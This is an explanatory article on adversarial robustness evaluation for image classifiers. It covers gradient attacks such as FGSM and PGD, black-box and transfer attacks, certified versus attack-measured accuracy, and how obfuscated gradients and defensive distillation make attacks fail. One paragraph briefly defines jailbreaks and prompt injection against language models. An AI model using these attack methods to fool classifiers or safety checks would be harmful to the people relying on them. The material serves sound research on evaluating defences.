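# Obfuscated gradients and why attack-based evaluations cannot certify robustness

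## What does a robustness score measure?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers usually measure it with an attack, a program that searches for such alterations. They run the attack on a set of test inputs and report the percentage that the model still answers correctly. This score depends on the attack as well as the model, and many defences that scored well against one attack failed against another. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named one common cause, obfuscated gradients, in which the design of the defence makes the gradients that most attacks follow unreliable without removing the model's errors.

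Some of the people who run these tests worry about real attackers, such as a malware writer who wants a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless. Others have no particular attacker in mind. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that imagining an attacker also helps find the worst-case behavior of a system that will face unpredictable conditions, and helps compare machine perception with human perception. Most of the vocabulary comes from image classification, where the problem is easiest to state.

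### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a list of scores. The input numbers are the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The output scores, one per class, are called logits. If $z(x)$ stands for the logits on input $x$, the model's answer is the class with the highest logit, $f(x) = \arg\max_i z(x)_i$. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities.

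The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the model is, given its weights $\theta$, an input $x$ and the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. During training, backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the optimizer then moves the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss.

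An attacker can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. Computing it takes about as much work as one training step, and it shows which small changes to the image increase the loss most.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

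An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within set limits so that the model $f$ gets it wrong. For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, it is a picture $x'$ such that $D(x, x') \le \varepsilon$ and $f(x') \ne y$, where $D$ measures distance and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The definition rests on the assumption that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows.

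Most papers use one of two distances. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single value moves, so a budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value shift at once by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. (Papers write this budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031.) The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change can be small under one norm and large under the other. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74. Changing just three values from 0 to 1 gives about 1.73, but its $\ell_\infty$ distance is 1, the largest possible.

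The budget is part of a threat model, the statement of what an attacker may change, know and query. The threat model normally also specifies whether the attacker's goal is any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong answer chosen beforehand (a targeted attack). Carlini and colleagues decide what the attacker knows by following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that the defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as a key or random numbers drawn fresh for each input. A claim of robustness is meaningless without a threat model, since an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same flat grey.

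Carlini and colleagues concede that few real attackers work within a pixel budget. They defend testing within one as a well-defined exercise, and think a model that fails the test will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

### How attacks search

The cheapest gradient attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

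$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by the full $\ell_\infty$ budget, increasing it where the gradient of the loss is positive and decreasing it where the gradient is negative. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other change within the budget could increase the loss more.

A linear score shows why such tiny changes add up. Take $s(x) = w^\top x$ over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker moves each value by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the score. Each move contributes only about 0.0003, but there are 3,072 of them, and together they shift the score by

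$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

If the score is the log-odds of the right class against a wrong one, the same downward shift can reduce confidence in the right answer from 62% to 38%. Random noise of the same size per pixel has almost no effect because the pixels' contributions mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change, the shift averages zero, and its typical size is about 0.017.

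In general the shift is $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ inputs with average weight size $m$, so it grows with the number of inputs while the change to each stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. FGSM is the exact worst-case attack on a truly linear classifier. With a budget of 0.25, it raised the error of their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

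Deep networks curve, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. After each step of size $\alpha$, the projection $\mathrm{Proj}$ puts the picture back within bounds, which for $\ell_\infty$ means clipping each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form for other norms, which replaces the sign of the gradient with the steepest direction under the chosen norm.

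Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They ran the experiment on their own networks with two small-image datasets, and a defence with a different design may behave differently.

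FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks because they need full access to the model's internals. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks more finely, by the information each one uses. Besides gradient-based attacks, it includes score-based attacks, which query the model on slightly different inputs and estimate the gradient from the changes in its output scores. Transfer attacks need no gradient from the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, builds adversarial examples on it, and tries them on the target.

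Decision-based attacks use only the model's final label. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original image in random steps, keeping a step only if the model still misclassifies the result. On a CIFAR-10 network, its final changes to the images were about as small as those of the best gradient attacks in their comparison. The attack needs a great many queries, but Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

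A white-box attacker can use every black-box method, so robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

### How scoring by attack began

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey, dates the field's start to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues questioned whether machine learning was fit for settings with an adversary. Spam filters were an early target. In 2013, two groups independently developed general attacks based on gradient optimisation.

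In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Their procedure descends the gradient of the detector's score and projects the file's features back if they exceed a maximum distance from the original, much as PGD does. They meant it to help designers test how a classifier degrades as a simulated attacker gains knowledge and freedom to make changes. The weaker of their two simulated attackers had to use a substitute classifier trained on similar data.

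Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every sample and network they tried. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable. Some examples also transferred between networks; 20.3% of those built on one small network fooled another of a different size.

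They also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data, but their search was too slow for that to be practical. FGSM was fast enough, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it for adversarial training, which became the standard defence. In adversarial training, the model trains on adversarial examples generated afresh as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues judged the result by attacking it. An ordinary network for handwritten digits got 89.4% of FGSM examples wrong, and after adversarial training it got 17.9% wrong.

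Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

Solving the inner maximization means finding the most damaging allowed change $\delta$ to each training image, which is the attacker's problem. Solving the outer minimization means finding the weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses PGD to approximate the solution. Each training step runs PGD on the current batch of images and then updates the weights on the altered versions.

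With large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle those examples but showed no robustness to PGD. Training on PGD examples worked better, but the seven attack steps per batch used in the CIFAR-10 experiments added seven gradient computations to every weight update, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Mądry and colleagues then published the networks and invited others to attack them.

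### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

The quantity that everyone would like to know is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every allowed change. For $N$ test images it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\#\big\{\, i : f(x') = y_i \ \text{ for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\big\}.$$

The words "for all" cause the trouble. Even if each of 3,072 pixel values could take only three positions, there would be $3^{3072}$ pictures to check around every image. An attack tries a minute fraction of them, and the evaluator counts the images on which it found nothing. An image that withstands every allowed change withstands the attack too, so the count can only overestimate robust accuracy on those test images. (As an estimate for images in general it also carries ordinary sampling error, in either direction.)

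Mądry and colleagues' published results for their CIFAR-10 network show how much the robustness score changes with the attack. Every attacked row uses the same model and the same perturbation budget, 8/255.

| Attack | Model used to build the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | Copy trained only on ordinary images | 85.6% |
| FGSM | Separately trained copy of the robust network | 67.0% |
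| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

An evaluator who tried only the first transfer attack would have reported that the network loses less than two points of accuracy under attack. Its robust accuracy on these images is at most 45.8%. The table gives no lower limit, because that would require a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's answer.

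Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack achieves its goal. Either measure is easy to convert to the other if it is clear which cases the success rate covers. Twenty-step PGD lowered the network's accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%, so it succeeded on about 48% of the images that the network had classified correctly. The criterion for success is stricter for targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label. On ImageNet, a photograph dataset with many similar classes, Athalye and colleagues counted a success only when the model gave a randomly selected wrong label, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is a minor error.

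Work on language models mostly reports attack success rates, particularly for jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection redirects a model from the user's task with text hidden in material the model reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer, from prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the user.

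An attack's success rate, on images or text, means little unless the reader knows whether the attack was static or adaptive. A static attack is a fixed attack or list of inputs that is not tailored to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works.

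## Why does a failed attack not show that a model is robust?

Robust accuracy counts an image $x$ only if the model correctly classifies every image in $N_\varepsilon(x)$, the set of allowed versions of $x$, including $x$ itself.

A successful attack shows that a model is not robust at $x$ by finding one image in $N_\varepsilon(x)$ that the model misclassifies, which anyone can check by running the model on it. A failed attack has tried only a few of the images in $N_\varepsilon(x)$, so the model may still misclassify one of the others. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way around a defence, while the defender must show that no attack can succeed.

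An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack was too weak to find the model's adversarial examples. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A mistake in the proof leaves the theorem unsupported but not disproved, and a weak attack leaves a claim of robustness in the same position.

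Trying more changes to the input still does not prove that a model is robust. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) show this in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* for an attack that tests $N$ random points. If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of the allowed inputs, all $N$ points miss the failures with probability $(1-p)^N$, which approaches 1 for any fixed $N$ as $p$ shrinks. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, a figure that Carlini and colleagues use to argue for deliberate attacks over random testing. A deliberate attack searches far better than chance, but it still tests only some of the allowed inputs.

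Some researchers think the resulting standards are harder on defences than on attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) observes that an attack paper may break one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across models, datasets and attackers who adapt. This is a fair complaint about how the field rewards work. A defender can ease the burden by claiming robustness under a narrower threat model, since Carlini and colleagues do not count an adversarial example outside the stated threat model as a break. But the claim must still hold for every change the threat model allows.

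### Adversarial risk, surrogate risk and obscurity

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the gap into a formula. Their adversarial risk is the average, over images drawn from the data, of the worst loss that any allowed change can cause:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

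Adversarial training approximates this maximum with PGD, and evaluators likewise substitute the picture $A(x)$ that some particular attack $A$ produces. This gives the surrogate risk:

$$\hat{R}(\theta, A) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, A(x), y)\big].$$

The difference between them is the model's obscurity to that attack:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, A) = R(\theta) - \hat{R}(\theta, A).$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, adversarial risk is one minus robust accuracy, and surrogate risk is one minus accuracy under the attack. Obscurity is then accuracy under the attack minus robust accuracy. It is never negative, because $A(x)$ is one of the allowed pictures.

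Obscurity is as hard to compute as adversarial risk, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues published had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, so its obscurity to FGSM on those images is at least 10.3 points. Its obscurity to the transfer attack, under which it had 85.6% accuracy, is at least 39.8 points.

Ordinary test accuracy does not have this gap, because we can check directly whether the model classifies each test image correctly. A sample may contain too many easy images or too many hard ones, but these errors average out over repeated samples, which makes the estimate unbiased, and they shrink as the sample grows. Under attack, we learn only whether a particular attack found an error. If the attack misses an error, the image counts as robust, and no opposite mistake offsets this. Uesato and colleagues therefore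 describe surrogate risk as biased downwards, which means that accuracy under attack is biased upwards.

A confidence interval does not solve this problem, because it accounts only for the choice of test images. On the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, a score of 45.8% has a 95% interval of about one percentage point either way. Accuracy under 20-step PGD on new images of the same kind would probably fall within that range, but true robust accuracy could still be 30%, or zero. A test set a hundred times larger would narrow the interval to a tenth of a point either way, but it would still be an interval for accuracy under PGD.

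Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation of a new defence would detect adversarial examples if they existed, which is easier to answer than whether they exist. The design of the defence often suggests an answer. For example, an attack that follows gradients is a poor test of a model that has no usable gradients. They used this reasoning to pick out several defences, and stronger attacks then cut the accuracy of most of them to nearly zero.

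### Bounds from above and below

Attacks limit robust accuracy only from above, while certificates limit it from below. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which someone has a certificate. On any fixed set of test images,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any attack}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because an image with a valid certificate is robust. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, describes attack and verification as approaching the same quantity from two sides.

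A failed verification is as inconclusive as a failed attack. Many verifiers reason about a simplified model that allows more behaviour than the real one. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that such a verifier may fail to certify an image because the image is vulnerable or because the simplification is too loose. An image with neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example is undecided.

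Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, two attacks run on all ten, and a verifier proves two of them safe.

| Images | Attack A | Attack B | Verifier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Finds an error | Finds nothing | No proof | Not robust |
| 3 | Finds an error | Finds an error | No proof | Not robust |
| 4, 5, 6 | Finds nothing | Finds an error | No proof | Not robust |
| 7, 8 | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | No proof | Undecided |
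| 9, 10 | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Proof | Robust |

Attack A breaks three images, for a score of 70%. Attack B breaks four, for a score of 60%. Together they break six, so at most 40% of the images are robust, and the two proofs show that at least 20% are. Robust accuracy is 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on whether images 7 and 8 are robust.

An evaluator who reported the lower of the two scores would say 60%, which is 20 points above the highest value the evidence allows. The right procedure takes the worst result for each image and then averages, which is what Carlini and colleagues recommend. Writing $s_a(x)$ as 1 if image $x$ survives attack $a$ and 0 if it does not,

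$$\underset{x}{\text{mean}} \; \min_a \; s_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \; \underset{x}{\text{mean}} \; s_a(x).$$

Here the left side is 40% and the right side is 60%. The gap is large because A and B break mostly different images. Carlini and colleagues add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the worst result per image.

The example also shows why one attack's score does not bound another's. B does better than A overall and still misses images 1 and 2, so neither attack contains the other. A third attack, C, could score anywhere from 100%, if it breaks nothing, to 20%, if it breaks everything without a certificate. The 70% and 60% already on the table do nothing to narrow that range. (They would if C began by running A and kept its successes, in which case C could not score above 70%.)

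Such scores also don't show which of two models is more robust. If a second model scores 50% on the same ten images under its own evaluation and has no certificates, its robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 50%. The first model's is between 20% and 40%, so either could be more robust.

Running more attacks can lower the upper bound on robustness but does not show how far that bound is from the true value. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls the worst result over a pool of attacks the "attack frontier" and points out that there is no evidence of how close current ensembles come to the true worst case.

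### How to defeat a fixed attack without gaining security

An attack might fail by bad luck. A defender can also make a given attack fail, on purpose or by accident, without removing any of the model's errors.

Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, illustrates this with a toy cipher. Rot-13 encrypts a message by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that *a* becomes *n*, and moving each letter back 13 places breaks it. If the designer switches to 14 places, the old attack produces gibberish, so rot-14 would count as secure if a cipher only had to withstand all earlier attacks. But the attacker can break it by moving each letter back 14 places. The designer could try other rotations, and then any of the $26!$ ways of substituting letters for one another, but these are insecure too. Carlini claims that, for neural networks, there are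 often thousands of such fixes against any fixed attack, however powerful.

For a neural network, rounding is enough. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, describes a staircase function that rounds a number up to the next multiple of $1/c$:

$$h(z) = \frac{\lceil cz \rceil}{c}.$$

The rounding step can go anywhere in a model. Applying it to the logits with $c = 1000$ changes a logit of 4.2137 to 4.214 and one of 1.0529 to 1.053.

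Rounding the logits up hardly changes the model's predictions. It never reverses the order of two logits, and it can make them equal only if they were less than 0.001 apart. The rounded network therefore also misclassifies any image for which the original network gave a wrong class the highest logit by at least 0.001.

The gradient, however, is gone. Between steps the staircase is flat, so its slope $h'(z)$ is zero except at the jumps. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers,

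$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \cdot h'(z) \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial x},$$

and one factor of zero makes the whole product zero. FGSM takes the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the original image. PGD starts from a random point within the budget and stays there, so it has turned into a test with random noise, to which ordinary networks are not very sensitive.

Suppose the original network has 95% accuracy on unaltered images and PGD reduces it to zero. Rounding the logits raises the accuracy measured with the same PGD code to about 95%. Robust accuracy is still about zero, so the model's obscurity to PGD has risen from zero to about 95 points. An attacker who knows about the rounding can remove it, run PGD on the original logits, and feed the resulting images to the rounded model.

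As an alternative to rounding, Uesato and colleagues mention replacing the softmax with a hard maximum, which outputs 1 for the highest-scoring class and 0 for the rest. This also flattens the gradient without changing any label.

### Could a strong enough attack settle the matter?

One might argue that an attack does not have to be perfect. If PGD finds nearly all the adversarial examples, the measured robust accuracy is nearly right, and a proof takes a lot of computation to remove a small error.

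This can be tested on small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) translates a network and a perturbation budget into constraints for an optimisation solver. Given enough time, the solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none. For four networks of the same architecture, each trained for a different $\ell_\infty$ budget, it reached one of these two answers for all 10,000 test images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The results give all three terms of the chain of bounds.

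| Budget (pixels from 0 to 1) | Certified by an earlier, looser method | Exact robust accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.2% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| 0.3 | 65.0% | 74.2% | 77.3% |
| 0.4 | 37.5% | 51.0% | 60.8% |

At the smallest perturbation budget, PGD is only 0.3 percentage points too low in its estimate of how many images can fool the network. At the largest, it is nearly 10 points too low because it misses about a fifth of those images. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss an image when its nearest adversarial example required nearly the full budget.

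For another network, trained by a different method for a budget of 0.1, accuracy under PGD was 88.5%. The solver found more adversarial examples, which lowered the upper bound to 85.6%, but it ran out of time on many images and could prove the network robust on only 69.2%. The PGD score can't be used to tell whether the network was robust on the remaining 16% of images or the search had failed to find adversarial examples for them.

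These results partly support the reply, since PGD comes close to the exact answer on some networks at some budgets. But Tjeng and colleagues learned this by computing the exact answer, and the four networks in the table had only about 4,800 hidden units each. Applying the conclusion to a new model assumes that PGD works as well there, and the rounded network shows that this assumption can fail badly even when the model's errors are the same. Zimmermann and colleagues stress that an attack's strength depends on the defence. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the attack would probably have succeeded on a vulnerable model of the same design.

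Gokavarapu and colleagues name two conditions, and knowing that either holds would let an evaluator treat a failed attack as proof of robustness, or nearly so. One is that the failing inputs, if there are any, take up at least some known share of the allowed set. If that share is one in a thousand, the probability that 3,000 random points all miss the failing inputs is at most 5%, and the evaluator can make that probability as small as needed by drawing more points.

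With many pixels the condition fails even for a linear classifier. In the earlier example of a linear score with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the worst allowed change shifts the score by about 0.96. Suppose a shift of 0.5 is enough to change the answer. An attacker who follows the gradient gets there in one step. For a change chosen uniformly at random within the budget, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, gives

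$$P(\text{shift} \ge 0.5) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{0.5^2}{2 \cdot 3072 \cdot (0.01 \cdot 8/255)^2}\right) < 10^{-179}.$$

Random sampling would almost never find the inputs on which the model fails, even though the right search method can find them easily.

The other condition is that the search is provably exhaustive. Let the margin be the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and suppose it cannot fall by more than $K$ per unit of distance. If every allowed picture lies within distance $r$ of a tested picture, and the margin at every tested picture exceeds $Kr$, then no allowed picture is an adversarial example. This argument is sound, but it requires a proven value of $K$ and, for an image with thousands of pixel values, usually an impossible number of test points. In a related analysis of attacks that paraphrase text, *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial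 Attacks* (2026), the gap between a finite search and the full set of attacks also depends on how well the search covers the space. The paper recommends reporting the search procedure along with any failure.

CLEVER, a robustness score, estimates $K$ instead of proving it. It measures gradients at random points near an image and extrapolates to the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. Dividing the margin by this slope estimates how large a change the model can withstand, without running any attack. Goodfellow objected to the whole approach because "an estimate of a bound is not a bound," and he used his staircase as a counterexample to CLEVER. If every sampled gradient is zero, the estimated slope is zero, as it would be for a constant model, so the score rates the model as extremely robust.

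Weng, Zhang and colleagues responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They tested an ImageNet network whose input was coarsely rounded, and computed the gradients as though the rounding were absent. Averaged over 100 images, with the runner-up class as the target, the CLEVER score was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with it, so the rounding no longer looked like a defence. This solves the problem for an evaluator who knows about the rounding, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. He was worried about evaluators who don't know, because CLEVER gives no warning when something else has flattened the gradients.

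A failed gradient-based attack would show that a model is robust only if the evaluator knew that climbing the loss from the chosen starting points leads to an adversarial example whenever one exists. But the climb can get stuck, as on the staircase. Tramèr and colleagues also found defence evaluations whose loss was such a poor proxy for a wrong answer that even an optimiser guaranteed to find the highest loss might miss an adversarial example.

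If an attack were proven to find an adversarial example whenever one exists, its failure would certify robustness. Li and colleagues note that such an attack amounts to a complete verifier, a method that settles every case correctly, and that complete verification is NP-complete for the standard kind of network. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time attack has this property for all such networks. An attack might still have it for a narrower class of models, but someone would have to prove that it does.

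## What are obfuscated gradients, and how do they arise?

Rounding a network's logits, as in the staircase example, stops PGD without correcting any of the network's errors. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) named this kind of defence "gradient masking", meaning a technique that produces a model without useful gradients. Its example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. The classifier's output is constant within each region and changes abruptly at the borders, so a gradient attack has no useful gradient to follow. But an attacker can often fool it with adversarial examples built on a smoothed version of the same classifier.

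Papernot and colleagues' attack trains a substitute network on labels that the target returns, then transfers adversarial examples from the substitute to the target. One target was a handwritten-digit network adversarially trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15. FGSM examples computed on the target itself with a budget of 0.3 succeeded 10.1% of the time, while examples from the substitute succeeded 38.5% of the time. The substitute attack did better despite using less information because the target's gradients were misleading.

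Later definitions of gradient masking are broader. Goodfellow includes any defence that breaks attacks by making the gradient useless, whether it is too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines gradients as masked if their local direction does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

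Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for a special case of gradient masking, in which the defence's design necessarily causes the masking. They contrast this with defences that learn to break gradient descent during training. They chose "obfuscated" because the defence's creator has hidden the gradient information, though often unintentionally. Seven of the nine defences they examined from a 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients.

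### Three ways a design can break the gradient

Athalye and colleagues sort obfuscated gradients into three types: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding.

A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect. The usual cause is a step with no useful slope, such as rounding each pixel to a few levels before the image enters the network. As with rounded logits, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Numerical error can also shatter the gradient of a function that is mathematically smooth.

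A gradient can also be correct at a point but useless for an attack. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which activations survive, so the output jumps. In their 2020 work on adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin between the two leading logits while changing an image by at most 0.1%. The margin repeatedly stayed roughly constant and then jumped to a new value. The gradient describes the slope of one plateau but gives no information about the jump at its edge. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, it seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

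Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness at test time, either inside the network or in a transformation of the image, such as random resizing. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, and the defence then classifies the altered image with another. Suppose the randomness adds noise to each component of the gradient, with a standard deviation ten times the component's true size. A single gradient then has the right sign for only about 54% of the components. In the earlier example of a linear score with 3,072 weights, an FGSM step based on this gradient would shift the average score by about 0.08 instead of 0.96. Averaging the gradient over 100 draws gives the right sign for about 84% of the components, and a step based on that average produces roughly two thirds of the full shift. An attack that uses one draw per step therefore underestimates how vulnerable the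 model is.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. Some defences clean an image by running a network repeatedly, using each output as the next input. Backpropagation has to go through every pass, as if the passes were layers of one very deep network, and it multiplies their slopes together. If each pass halves the gradient, 150 passes multiply it by $2^{-150}$, which single precision, the usual 32-bit number format, rounds to zero. If each pass doubles it, 128 passes multiply it by $2^{128}$, which is larger than any number the format can hold. A very large gradient is of little use even when the computer can store it. The model's output probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so a very steep slope can only continue for a tiny distance, and an attack step of normal size goes far beyond it.

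### How confidence can erase a gradient

Numerical error often enters at the softmax. For cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to logit $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes and a correct logit that leads by 20, the probability $p$ of the correct class satisfies

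$$1 - p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{20}} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}.$$

Just below 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so the computer stores $p$ as exactly 1 and $p - 1$ gives zero. The other class's component, $p_j - 0$, stays nonzero much longer because single precision can represent numbers far smaller than $6 \times 10^{-8}$.

| Lead of the correct logit | Exact value of $1-p$ | Computed gradient, correct class | Computed gradient, other class |
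|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $6.7 \times 10^{-3}$ | $-6.7 \times 10^{-3}$ | $6.7 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 20 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 50 | $1.9 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0 | $1.9 \times 10^{-22}$ |
| 110 | $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$ | 0 | 0 |

When the correct logit leads the wrong one by 20, the gradient still has a component that raises the wrong logit, but the component that would lower the correct one is zero. If the code computes the wrong class's probability as $1 - p$, both components are zero. At a lead of 110, both are zero however the code computes them, and FGSM returns the original image.

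Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't make the model robust. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model classifies every image as it did before, but a gap of 1.1 between the top two logits becomes 110.

### Defensive distillation

One well-known defence did almost exactly this. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides the logits before exponentiating them:

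$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same architecture on these probabilities instead of the hard labels, using the same temperature. At test time, the defender sets the temperature back to 1.

Against an attack that changes a small number of pixels, distillation reportedly cut the success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.37 percentage points, and the gradients the attack used shrank by factors of up to $10^{30}$. A follow-up paper, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

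Papernot and colleagues attributed the small gradients to smoothness. For fixed logits, the derivative of the softmax contains a factor of $1/T$, so a high temperature makes the network less sensitive to its input. They expected the weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, but said the explanation needed more formal analysis.

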